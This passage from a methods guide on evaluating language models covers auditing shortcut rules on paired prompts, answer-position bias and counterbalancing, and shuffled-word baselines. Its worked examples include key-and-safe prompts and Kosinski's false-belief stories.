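1. List simple rules that don't use the fact under test. Start with a fixed answer, the first colour, the last colour, the most and least frequent colours, and the colour nearest to the queried word.
2. Write down what each rule gives for every prompt. Decide in advance how it breaks ties, and count "green" or no answer as wrong.
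3. Score each rule on every pair separately and then on the whole set.
4. If a rule beats chance on the whole set, add a pair on which it fails, or change the wording in both prompts.
5. Score all the rules again, since a change that defeats one rule may help another.

On the two pairs above, always answering "red" gets two of the four prompts right, and so does answering with the first colour mentioned. Answering with the last colour mentioned gives "green" and gets none right. But answering with the last colour before the word "safe" gets all four right, because the key always comes before its lock. A model could therefore pass without using the verb "opens".

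Two more pairs remove this advantage by putting the lock first. Pair 3 begins "The safe opens with the red key. The drawer opens with the blue key." Pair 4 reverses the order of those two sentences. Both continue with "The green key is lost" and the same question, and each has a second prompt with red and blue swapped. The table shows how many of the two prompts in each pair are answered correctly. In the table, "safe" refers to the word's first occurrence in the prompt.

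| Rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Total of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First colour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second colour | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Last colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last colour before "safe" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| First colour after "safe" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest words from "safe" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

None of these rules now scores above 50%. The columns matter as much as the totals, because if a model later succeeds on pairs 1 and 3 and fails on pairs 2 and 4, an evaluator can recognise the first-colour rule.

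The audit could continue indefinitely. The rule "choose the colour in the same sentence as 'safe'" still gives the right answer to all eight prompts. Replacing "The green key is lost" with "The green key lies beside the safe" defeats that rule, because two colours now appear in sentences with "safe", but a slightly longer rule would still work. Eventually a rule is so close to the relation under test that following it counts as success. The evaluator has to decide where that point is, and should state which rules the design excludes.

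### The colliding balls

Hobbhahn and Lieberum wrote a similar test for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one text, a blue ball hits a red one, the red ball hits a green one, and the green ball drops into a hole. The model is asked which ball started the chain. The switched version swaps the first two sentences. The answer is blue in both versions, so they check the effect of order but aren't a pair in the sense used here.

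Switching the order exposes a model that follows the rule "name the first colour", because the rule gives the correct answer, blue, in the normal order but red in the switched one. A model that always answers "blue" passes in both orders, but exchanging the colours would expose it. Neither control exposes a model that names the colour that occurs only once. The colour of the ball that starts the chain appears once in any order because nothing hits that ball, while each of the other balls appears once when another ball hits it and again when it moves on.

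Two parallel chains of events can keep both candidate answers in fixed positions. Prompt 1 could read "The blue ball hit the red ball. The yellow ball hit the green ball. The red ball fell into the hole. The green ball stopped at the edge. Which ball sent another ball into the hole?" The answer is blue. Prompt 2 swaps "red" and "green" in the third and fourth sentences only, and the answer becomes yellow. Blue and yellow each occur once, in the same place, in both prompts. A fixed rule based on how often the colours occur, or on the positions of blue and yellow, therefore gives the same answer twice and gets at most one prompt right. A further pair should reverse the order of the third and fourth sentences, because otherwise the third sentence always describes the ball that falls into the hole.

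Hobbhahn and Lieberum's results also show that the audit should cover worked examples. Switching the sentences had a large effect on the largest GPT-3 model when the prompt contained no examples, and little effect with one or five. But those examples had the same order as the question, so the model could have learned the answer's position from them. When the examples used one order and the question the other, accuracy with examples fell by about 20 percentage points. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and GPT-3 is several generations old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. Still, any model could use the same shortcut, so the audit should score the rule "copy the answer's position from the examples" along with the others.

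### Distractors that change answers without being chosen

*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the position of distractors that a model would almost never choose affects its answers, using 600 questions with 20 options each. The researchers first asked the model a yes/no question about each option alone and called the three highest-scoring options the candidates. For most questions, those three held at least 99.9% of Qwen3-8B's probability. The researchers then rearranged different parts of the list and counted how many answers changed.

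| What moved | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three candidates | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the other 17 options | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 options | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Moving only the options that the model had all but ruled out was enough to change some answers. Every candidate kept its position and letter, so a preference for either can't explain those changes. The first two rows add up to more than the third, so the two kinds of move affect many of the same questions and their effects can't be added.

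Moving the other options changed 30.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers when the model was uncertain (its top candidate had scored below 0.9) and 10.7% when its top candidate had scored higher. Moving distractors between paired prompts is thus most likely to change the answer when the prompts are hard for the model, which interferes with the evaluator's attempt to interpret such changes.

The distance between a distractor and the correct answer can matter too. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) placed the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one either next to it or away from it. Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model from Anthropic, chose that wrong option at a rate of 43.6% when it was adjacent and 33.4% when it was not. Accuracy was about 67% in both cases, so these rates are presumably shares of the wrong answers. The placement affected which wrong option the model chose but hardly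 changed how often it was wrong, so an evaluator who records only whether answers are correct would miss the effect.

Counterbalancing also works less well on long lists. A common method rotates the list so that each option occupies each position once, and averages the results. On Huang and colleagues' two sets of questions, shuffling the options changed 17.0% and 18.7% of Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers, and still changed 10.3% and 11.3% of the averaged ones. Rotation leaves most options with the same neighbours, and covers only 20 of the roughly 2.4 quintillion possible orders of a 20-option list. With two options, rotation covers both possible orders, and averaging brought the changes below 1%. This favours designs like the keys, in which two target answers swap positions and everything else stays fixed.

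Huang and colleagues' remedy, Runoff, does not use the input order. It scores each option alone, ranks the best few by score alone, and compares them in every rotation of that ranking. With Runoff, shuffling the options changed no answers on either model. The method suits someone who needs a stable decision, but it is less suitable for measuring how a model answers an ordinary prompt because it replaces that prompt with several others.

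### When the correct answer always comes first

A test that always puts the correct answer in the same position can greatly misstate accuracy. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a small network to read a language model's internal states and pick which of two replies a person had preferred. The replies were in random order during training, but the original test always put the preferred reply first. A rerun of that test on 8,552 pairs gave an accuracy of 94.9%, which fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply was placed second.

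The network chose the first reply in both orders in 75.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it was right in both orders in about 19% of pairs and wrong in both in about 5%. Most of the original score came from the order of the replies.

Kirin then separated the two influences with the same half-difference and half-sum as for log-odds. The network preferred the correct reply in 64.7% of pairs when only the content-dependent part of the score was used. It had learned something about people's preferences, but far less than one would infer from 94.9%. The remaining part of the score, the order offset, is positive when the network favours the first reply.

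| Pass through the training data | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders combined | Average order offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

In the second column, the network seems to peak after two passes and then collapse. Kirin originally credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training near the peak. When both orders are combined, there is no peak, and the apparent collapse comes from the order offset disappearing.

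In the original work, Kirin checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, and Kirin concluded that the network behaved well. But adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this check couldn't detect a constant preference for the first reply. Comparing accuracy in the two orders would have revealed this preference.

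These numbers show how far a fixed order can distort a score, but the network is not a language model answering a prompt, so they don't predict how large the bias would be in one.

### How averaging can make a fixed choice look undecided

Running both orders is not enough, because the average can hide differences between them. The problem is worst when there is no correct answer to compare with. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible sides labelled A and B. They asked each question 40 times, with the labels swapped in 20. A model that picks each side about half the time looks undecided.

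On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times under each of the two labellings. It therefore chose each side 20 times, and the average was 0.50. Won and colleagues call this position lock, meaning that the model returns the same letter whatever the letter stands for. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed, and chose the same side 93% of the time.

The arithmetic is simple. Let a1 be the share of A answers when side one has label A, and a2 the share of A answers when side one has label B. The average share for side one is

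(a1 + 1 − a2) / 2

This average equals 0.5 whenever a1 and a2 are equal. It is therefore the same for a model that always answers B (a1 = a2 = 0) and a model that picks at random (a1 = a2 = 0.5). A report should give both a1 and a2 so that readers can distinguish these cases.

Won and colleagues score each model from 0, if it splits evenly on every dilemma, to 1, if it always takes the same side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which would normally suggest almost no commitment, but it answered B 95% of the time and its usual letter stayed the same on all 18 dilemmas. Opus scored 0.34, and its usual letter stayed the same on 11 of the 18. On the other seven, it scored 0.62, so it did take sides where its answers followed the content.

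A count of repeated letters needs its own baseline, because an undecided model will sometimes favour the same letter under both labellings by luck. With 20 answers per labelling, A and B each have a 0.412 probability of winning a majority, and the rest are ties. The same letter wins twice with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or on about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are above that level, but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 could be chance, and Won and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. Asking more often raises this baseline towards one half because ties become rarer, so extra answers help only if the evaluator tests the letter counts themselves.

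Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the index have a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence, because a locked dilemma contributes almost nothing to the index by construction. Their tests of the same model under different set-ups are more informative. Opus chose the same letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line client, on 39% through the direct API, and on 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's share fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning on. The position preference therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, so an evaluator should record the client and the reasoning setting and keep both the same across the two orders.

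Scoring errors can also make a dilemma look locked when it isn't. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 responses were refusals or hedges. The original scoring program still extracted a letter from the text of these responses, and the dilemma counted as locked until the researchers corrected the program.

When the prompts do have correct answers, separate accuracy figures for the two orders expose a fixed choice in the same way.

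### When random placement is enough

Many evaluators simply put the correct answer in a random slot. For the average accuracy over a large set, this is enough to stop a model from scoring above chance by position alone. Suppose there are n slots, the model picks slot i with probability p_i without reading the options, and the answer stands in slot i with probability q_i. The model is right with probability

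p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + … + p_nq_n

With uniform random placement every q_i is 1/n, and the sum is 1/n however strong the preference is.

Jeong and colleagues consider random placement insufficient. They ask the model thousands of meaningless questions to estimate its preference for each slot, then put correct answers in a slot with a probability inversely proportional to that preference. They state as a theorem that pure position guessing then succeeds at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of slots. Their proof shows that the rate is at most 1/n, and that it equals 1/n only for a model with no preference. If a model picks the first of two slots 80% of the time, the correct answer would be there 20% of the time, and the model would be right in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. Random placement would give 50%.

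Inverse placement therefore penalises a biased model, whereas random placement is neutral. It also makes position predict correctness again, in the opposite direction. In this example, always choosing the second slot is right 80% of the time, so the design fails the audit of simple rules. The preference measured on meaningless questions may also differ from the preference on real ones, because Gemma 4's preference varied so much with wording.

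Putting the correct answer where the model is least likely to choose it is more useful as a stress test. When Jeong and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Haiku, its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. In a separate experiment, random order lowered it only from 67.6% to 64.6%. They took the larger drop to mean that the usual score overstates the model's ability. But the bias works against the model in the 53.3% score and in its favour in Kirin's 94.9%, so neither score estimates how the model would perform without the bias.

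Random placement is not enough in several common situations:

- **Small sets.** Chance can put the answer first too often. For a model that always picks the first of two slots, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and about 12 with 18. Assigning exactly half of the answers to each slot removes this variation at no cost.
- **Paired prompts.** If each prompt gets its own random order, the distractors move between the two prompts, and the move may change the answer. The evaluator should draw one order per pair and use it for both prompts.
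- **Measuring what the model can tell apart.** Random order balances the bias across questions but leaves it in every answer. Kirin's network would have scored 57.1% in random order after the second pass, compared with 64.7% when both orders were combined for each pair.
- **Questions without a correct answer.** A random order for each question can't show whether a model split its choices because it was undecided or because it kept choosing the same slot.

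Running each item in both answer orders doubles the number of prompts, so an evaluator with a fixed budget can test only half as many items. An evaluator ranking models by average accuracy usually learns more from 1,000 items in balanced random order than from 500 items in both orders. Testing 500 items in both orders is better for supporting a claim that a model responds to one small difference between two prompts, because the evaluator can check for each item whether the answer followed the content or the position.

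## Shuffling the input to see what the words alone produce

The shuffled-input baseline measures how much of a model's answer comes from the words, regardless of their order. The evaluator puts the words of the context in random order, leaves the question intact, and records the model's answers. Counterbalancing does not measure this, because it only tests whether position affects the model's answers.

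One shuffled prompt for the two keys is "opens the blue key the drawer red the safe opens key the", followed by the unshuffled "The key that opens the safe is". The text no longer shows which key opens the safe. If the model answers "red" to 80% of these prompts, the words alone bias it towards "red", so a "red" answer to the original prompt 1 is weak evidence that the model used the sentences.

### Running the baseline

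1. Separate the context from the question and shuffle only the context. If the question changes too, a different answer may come from a different reading of the task.
2. Remove capitals and full stops from the context, because "The" and "safe." mark where sentences began and ended. Run the unshuffled text in this stripped form as well, so that the two versions differ only in order.
3. Shuffle whole words and tokenize afterwards. Shuffling tokens can scatter the pieces of a word such as "turquoise", which destroys the word along with the order.
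4. Draw many random orders for each item, store the random seed, and give every model the same orders.
5. Make the model answer at once, by ending the prompt where the answer word belongs.
6. Record whether each answer is A, B or neither, along with the log-odds.

In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models on shuffled text in ten European languages, after removing capitals and punctuation for the reason given in step 2. They also compared shuffling words with shuffling tokens. Token shuffling made the text harder to predict, especially in languages such as Finnish, whose words tend to consist of more tokens.

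The fifth step matters because a model that can write freely may solve the problem some other way. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave models competition maths problems without the reasoning text that normally precedes the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3% when it could write freely and none when it had to complete "Thus, the answer is". With a shuffled story, free writing would let a model guess the original order before answering.

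The 12 words of the keys context have 4,989,600 distinct orders, so the evaluator has to sample them. If the model answers "red" about half the time, 100 shuffles estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 shuffles reduce it to 0.5 points. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) uses a single fixed order for each passage and repeats the analysis with 20 orders to see how much the choice matters. One order per item can be enough for an average over many items, but not for a claim about one item. Extra shuffles of one story give no information about other stories.

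### Why the baseline has no accuracy

When two prompts share one bag of words, every shuffle of prompt 1 is also a shuffle of prompt 2. The shuffled text therefore has no correct answer. Suppose the model answers A in a share a of the shuffles, B in a share b, and something else in a share n. These shares are the same for both prompts. An evaluator who nevertheless counts A as correct for prompt 1 and B as correct for prompt 2 gets an accuracy of

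(a + b) / 2 = (1 − n) / 2

If the model always names one of the two colours, this figure is 50% whatever its preference, as it is for any policy that ignores the difference between the prompts. The shares a, b and n show the preference directly.

Each colour comes first in half of all orders, so averaging the log-odds over the shuffles cancels out any preference for the first or last colour. Each colour also occurs once, so word counts can't favour either. An average of 2 then means that the model prefers "red" to "blue" when it sees these words before this question. The earlier example had a bias of 2 on the intact prompts. A shuffled average near 2 would suggest that a standing preference for "red" explains that bias, whereas an average near zero would suggest that the preference appears only when the text is readable.

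If one target word occurs more often than the other, the baseline combines the model's preference for a word with the effect of how often that word occurs. The evaluator can separate the two effects by exchanging the words throughout the input, shuffling again, and comparing the two average log-odds as for a swap pair. Half their sum is the preference for the word, and half their difference is the advantage of being more frequent.

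### Words, clauses and sentences

Shuffling larger pieces keeps more of the meaning, and with it a correct answer.

| What the evaluator shuffles | Example from prompt 1 | Does it still have a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| All words | opens the blue key the drawer red the safe opens key the | No |
| Words within each sentence | key the red safe opens the. drawer blue the key opens the. | Red, if sharing a sentence with "safe" counts |
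| Clauses | The blue key / opens the safe / opens the drawer / The red key | It depends on the order |
| Sentences | The blue key opens the drawer. The red key opens the safe. | Red |

Only the first row is a baseline for the words alone. Shuffling sentences keeps both facts about the keys, so it tests the effect of position, as the pairs with reversed sentences did. In a story about events, shuffling sentences can also change the outcome. If "she put it in the box" and "she put it in the basket" swap places, the object ends up in a different container.

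Clause shuffles need to be scored separately according to what they state. The four pieces in the table can be arranged in 24 orders. "Opens the safe" directly follows the red key in six of them and the blue key in another six. In the other 12, it follows "opens the drawer" or comes first. So a quarter of the shuffles state the original fact and a quarter state its opposite, and an average over all 24 would hide whether the model follows either.

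Chen and colleagues show how much the effect of a shuffle depends on the task. They took the reasoning text that a model had written for a problem, shuffled it, and made the same model answer at once. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1:

| What they shuffled | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.7% | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| Lines | 89.7% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
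| Words within each line | 90.3% | 65.7% | 78.8% |
| All words | 89.7% | 27.2% | 69.7% |
| All tokens | 16.3% | 20.8% | 56.1% |

Every answer to the maths problems is a whole number below 1,000. That number usually appears somewhere in the reasoning text, and shuffling the words leaves it intact. When Chen and colleagues masked all digits, accuracy fell to zero. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy far more on programming problems, because the answer is a whole program rather than a single word that the model can pick out. Chen and colleagues report that shuffling lines lowers accuracy by less than half a point in all three fields, but in their results for another model, OLMo-3.1, accuracy on programming falls from 55.9% to 46.3%.

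### Shuffles that keep chosen features

An evaluator can run a free shuffle and then a stricter one that preserves some feature of the input. If an effect appears against the free shuffle but disappears against the stricter one, the preserved feature accounts for it. Statisticians call these nested permutations.

Araújo (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Distinctive-Feature Constraints on Segmental Triphones*, applied two shuffles to the sounds of words in 17 languages. The first shuffled the sounds freely, and neighbouring sounds differed more from each other in real words than in the shuffled ones. The second kept vowels in vowel positions and consonants in consonant positions. This removed the difference between real and shuffled words, so the alternation of vowels and consonants was enough to explain it. A second pattern, in how one transition between sounds relates to the next, still distinguished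 real words from shuffled ones under the stricter shuffle in all 17 languages, so it needs another explanation. Araújo ran each shuffle with 20 random seeds.

In the keys example, the stricter shuffle would keep the sentence frame and move colours only into colour slots and locks only into lock slots. This would produce only four texts, which are the four counterbalanced prompts from the previous section without the green key. Each has a correct answer, so a shuffle this strict is an ordinary paired test.

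The Mallows model, which Mayer Martins and colleagues used, grades the disorder instead. It gives each order π the probability

P(π) = e^(−θ d(π)) / Z

Here d(π) is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that would restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely. Positive values favour orders close to the original, and negative values favour orders close to its reverse. Mayer Martins and colleagues give the example "the robot paints the cat", which might become "robot the paints cat the" at θ = 1. The new order is two swaps away, so it is e^(−2), or 0.14, times as probable as the original. For a context of 12 words, θ = 1 produces about six swaps on average and θ = 0 produces 33.

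An evaluator can run both keys prompts at several values of θ and compute half the difference between their average log-odds. At θ = 0 this value should be zero apart from sampling error, because both prompts then produce the same shuffles. How quickly it falls as θ approaches 0 shows how sensitive the model is to shuffling. Light shuffles keep some of the original facts, so they can't be used to measure preference.

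In the study, text was hardest to predict around θ = 0, and reversed sentences were almost as easy to predict as the matching forward ones. But those models had been trained on reversed text. An ordinary model without that training may do much worse on a reversed prompt.

### Kosinski's scrambled stories

Kosinski (2023) made early use of the control in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. He tested models on false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue. Psychologists use these tasks to study how children learn to track what other people think.

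In the "unexpected contents" story, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". The model completes one sentence about what is in the bag and two about what Sam believes. The correct answers, in order, are popcorn, chocolate, chocolate. In the "unexpected transfer" story, someone leaves an object in a basket, and it ends up in a box while they are away. The correct answers are box, basket, basket.

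An early version of the paper tested whether word frequencies produced the answers. It gave GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of November 2022, 10,000 scrambled versions of one story of each type and left the questions intact.

| Story | Three answers | Share of scrambles |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Popcorn, popcorn, popcorn | 48% |
| Contents | Popcorn, chocolate, chocolate (correct for the original) | 5% |
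| Contents | Chocolate, popcorn, popcorn (correct with the two words exchanged) | 1% |
| Contents | Anything else | 46% |
| Transfer | Basket, basket, basket | 67% |
| Transfer | Box, basket, basket (correct) | 11% |
| Transfer | Anything else | 22% |

The scrambled contents story has no correct answer, as explained above, so Kosinski averaged the frequencies of the two possible patterns, which gives 3%. Picking between two words at random would produce a given pattern of three answers in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases. Both 3% and 11% are lower, so he concluded that word frequencies alone did not drive the answers.

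The conclusion holds for the complete pattern, since GPT-3.5 gave all three correct answers on the intact stories but seldom did so on the shuffled ones. It does not hold for the belief answers taken separately, which matter most in a test of false belief.

In the transfer story, the first two rows have "basket", the correct answer, for both belief questions. These rows cover 7,803 of the 10,000 scrambles, so GPT-3.5 answered both questions correctly at least 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Its true rate may be higher, because some of the other patterns may also have "basket" for both questions. If a model can answer both questions this often from a scrambled story, answering them correctly from the intact story shows little.

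The joint score does not show this because the correct pattern needs both words. A strong preference for "basket" raises accuracy on the belief questions but lowers it on the question about where the object is. A model that always answers "basket" gets every belief question right but has a joint score of zero, well below 12.5%.

If the model ignored the story and answered "basket" to each question independently with probability 0.874, it would answer "basket" all three times in 0.874³ = 67% of scrambles, which matches the table. It would give the correct pattern in 0.126 × 0.874² = 10% of scrambles, compared with the observed 11%, and both correct belief answers in 76%, compared with at least 78%. The real answers were probably not independent, but the calculation shows that a strong preference for one word would produce the correct pattern about as often as observed.

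The transfer story names the basket three times and the box twice, so frequency is an obvious possible explanation for the model favouring "basket" in the scrambles. The scrambles can't confirm this, since the model may favour the word for other reasons. Scrambling a version that names the box three times and the basket twice would have separated the effect of frequency from those other reasons.

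In the contents story the two words occur equally often, so frequency can't favour either, but a preference for "popcorn" remains. GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" all three times in 48% of scrambles, almost four times the rate for random picking. That figure is not conclusive by itself, because the 46% in the last row could include many scrambles with "chocolate" all three times. The two patterns in the middle rows are better evidence because each is the other with the words swapped, so a model without a preference should produce them about equally often. GPT-3.5 produced one 465 times and the other 77 times.

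A report of a shuffled-input control should give the shares of answers that were A, B or neither for each question before it gives any joint score. The last rows of Kosinski's table don't separate wrong patterns of the two target words from answers that used neither word.

### Reversed stories and true-belief controls

After reviewers and other researchers raised objections, Kosinski rebuilt the test. The later version has 40 tasks, each with eight short stories and two prompts per story. In one story, a character holds a false belief. Three more change a detail so that the belief becomes true: the character looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or someone tells the character what the bag contains. The remaining four are the same stories with the contents and the label swapped. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly.

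The reversed stories are swap pairs, so a rule that ignores word order cannot get both stories in a pair right. A model that follows a different rule, "the character is always wrong", will fail the true-belief stories. Shuffling the words would not reveal this second rule, because a model can follow it while still processing the text correctly.

Scoring all 16 prompts together makes sense for the real prompts, although it was misleading for the scrambled ones. A model that ignores beliefs and always names the real contents would correctly answer all eight contents prompts and the six belief prompts in the true-belief stories. It would get 14 of 16 right, or 87.5%, but solve no task under joint scoring, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. On a scrambled control, the evaluator is looking for a preference for one answer, which only the separate answers show.

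Scores fell most for the older models. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in the earlier version and 20% in the later one. ChatGPT-4 went from 95% to 75%, a score Kosinski compares to that of six-year-old children. The older model's score dropped partly because the tasks themselves had changed. Kosinski reports that it solved 60% of the revised tasks before he added the true-belief stories as controls, so those stories account for about 40 of the 70 points.

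He considers three explanations for the remaining successes: memory of similar stories, unknown language patterns, and actual tracking of what characters believe. He thinks the first two explain some of the answers. The eight-story design makes them less likely to explain a fully solved task, but it can't rule them out.

### False-belief tests since then

Ullman (2023) changed small details in the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by making a bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 often still gave the false-belief answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Kosinski similarly replies that such a failure may show a poor grasp of transparency. He adds that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to establish how often models fail. Both replies are fair, but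 they also apply to successes. An evaluator who doubts that a model understands "transparent" can ask it what someone looking at the bag would see.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, avoid the weakness of the basket story by naming each location exactly twice in every passage. They write 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios, varying which location comes first, which comes last, whether the character sees the object move, and whether the final sentence says what the character thinks or where the character looks. They score the log-odds of the old location against the new one.

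Of 41 models with public weights, 14 (34%) reliably shifted their log-odds in the right direction when the character's knowledge changed. The best models were right on 74.5% of the passages, the average model on 56.4%, and people on 82.7%. The models came from five families, and the largest in the main comparison had about 32 billion parameters, so the figures don't cover the strongest systems of 2026.

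Trott and colleagues also found that both models and people were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the final sentence used "John thinks" than when it used "John looks in". Shuffling the context but leaving the question intact preserves this effect of the verb, so an evaluator should run the baseline separately for each wording of the question.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) has models take actions that cause someone to believe something. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of causing a false belief were about 0.16 times the odds of causing a true one. At that ratio, a model that succeeded on 90% of the true-belief goals would succeed on about 59% of the false-belief goals. People also found the false-belief goals harder, so some gap is normal, and a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that a model relies on shortcuts.

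### Fragments that survive

Shuffling words at random can leave some of the original order intact. In a shuffle of n different words, any two neighbours stay together in the same order with probability 1/n. There are n − 1 such pairs, so about one survives on average, however long the text is. That is one pair in five for a six-word sentence and one in 99 for a 100-word passage. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou et al., 2022) reports that short sentences often keep original word pairs for this reason. Shuffling the whole context at once leaves fewer original pairs than shuffling each sentence separately.

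Shuffling a text in short blocks of words can preserve information that shuffling single words removes. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) compares shuffling single words with shuffling blocks of three words. For text far from the passage the model had to predict, shuffling single words removed 84% of the usable information and shuffling blocks removed 50%. At medium distance, the losses were 41% and 31%.

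A model may also need no fragments. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked questions about invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They shuffled the words of each fact and mixed in stray symbols. GPT-4o still answered 61% correctly, compared with 98% on the normal text. On simple arithmetic problems it fell from 95% to 25%. One likely reason it could still answer many questions about the facts is that a single fact often contains only one word of the right type. If the question asks for a percentage and the text contains only one, the model doesn't need the word order. The keys avoid this problem because the text always contains two colours.

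Small losses under shuffling can reflect an undemanding task. Ravishankar and colleagues tested models trained on shuffled sentences. These models scored on average only 3.3 points below a normally trained one on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, but 8.1 points below it on a group of tasks that depend more on context. That group included sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the reader can't tell who "he" is without knowing who explained what to whom. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the shuffled models had learned some normal word order, partly because the pieces of each word had stayed together in training.

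### Text unlike anything normal

Even a clean shuffle produces text that models rarely receive, so a preference measured on it may not hold for ordinary prompts. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal states of pairs of models. Their similarity was 0.47 when both models received the intact sentence and 0.44 when one received a paraphrase. It dropped to 0.22 when one received the words in random order, and to 0.21 when one received a plain list of words. Scrambling barely lowered the similarity in the first layer, but the gap widened in later layers.

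Models seem to treat shuffled text much like a list, which supports using it to measure what a collection of words produces. It is also a reason not to subtract the shuffled log-odds from the intact ones as if they measured the same bias. If the shuffled preference agrees with the bias from the swap pair, the two results support each other. If they disagree, the swap pair is the better guide to ordinary prompts, because both of its texts are readable. Blank or random-word contexts don't solve this problem, because they are unusual inputs too.

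### When the model puts the words back in order

Shuffling works as a control only if the model can't recover the original text. For a matched pair, the shuffled words don't reveal which prompt they came from, but a model could still reconstruct one of the two prompts and base its answer on that. The baseline would then reflect which prompt the model is more likely to reconstruct.

If the paired prompts don't contain the same words the same number of times, a model may be able to recover the original answer from the shuffled text. Kosinski's transfer story uses "basket" three times and "box" twice, and swapping the two words reverses those counts. A strong model could infer that the extra "basket" comes from the moment when someone takes the object out, and answer correctly for a good reason.

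The evidence on how well models restore text is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that the internal states of models reading disordered text moved closer to those for the normal text once the question appeared. The question, which the baseline leaves intact, therefore seems to help a model organise the words. However, Duan and colleagues had searched for strings that models could translate back, so random shuffles may be harder to restore.

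In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could restore scrambled text to its exact original order. A scrambled sentence often has several valid orders, so they used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one. They tested all 23 wrong orders of each expression, so a random guess among the other orders would succeed about 4% of the time. Without reasoning steps, none of the 12 models restored more than about 31%. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to reason first, its rate rose from 20.1% to 62.2%. This is another reason to require an immediate answer in the baseline. The tests ran between October 2025 and January 2026, and later models may do better.

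Longer sentences can be easier or harder to restore after shuffling, depending on how far the words move. *Language Re-generation* (2026) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained to restore disordered sentences. When the shuffle kept some words near their original neighbours, the models restored longer sentences more easily because these offered more clues. When words could move anywhere, the models did far worse on long sentences. A lightly shuffled long story is therefore the riskiest baseline, because the model may be able to restore it. Scrambling letters inside words can't replace shuffling the words, because models recover many scrambled words from their form, as *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports.

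An evaluator can check for reconstruction directly:

1. Take a sample of the shuffled contexts and, in a separate conversation, ask the model to restore the original text. Leave out the test question in one run and include it in another.
2. Mark each restored text by the fact that matters: the red key opens the safe, the blue key does, or neither is clear. Exact wording is a poor measure, since Kang and colleagues found that models often explained an expression correctly while getting its order wrong.
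3. If the original is recoverable in principle, count how often the restored text has the right fact.
4. For a matched pair, compare each restored text with the answer that the model gave to the same shuffle.

The comparison in the last step needs a baseline, because a steady preference for "red" would affect both the restored text and the answer. Suppose 70% of the answers are "red" and the red key opens the safe in 70% of the restored texts, and blue accounts for the rest in both cases. If the two were unrelated, they would agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the shuffles. Agreement in 90% would mean that the particular word order affects both, either through a surviving fragment such as "red safe" or through a version of the story the model pieces together.

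A model that fails to restore the shuffled text when asked may still use some of the original order when it answers. Agreement near 58% makes it unlikely that reconstruction explains the baseline, but doesn't rule it out.

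## Removing or blanking the context

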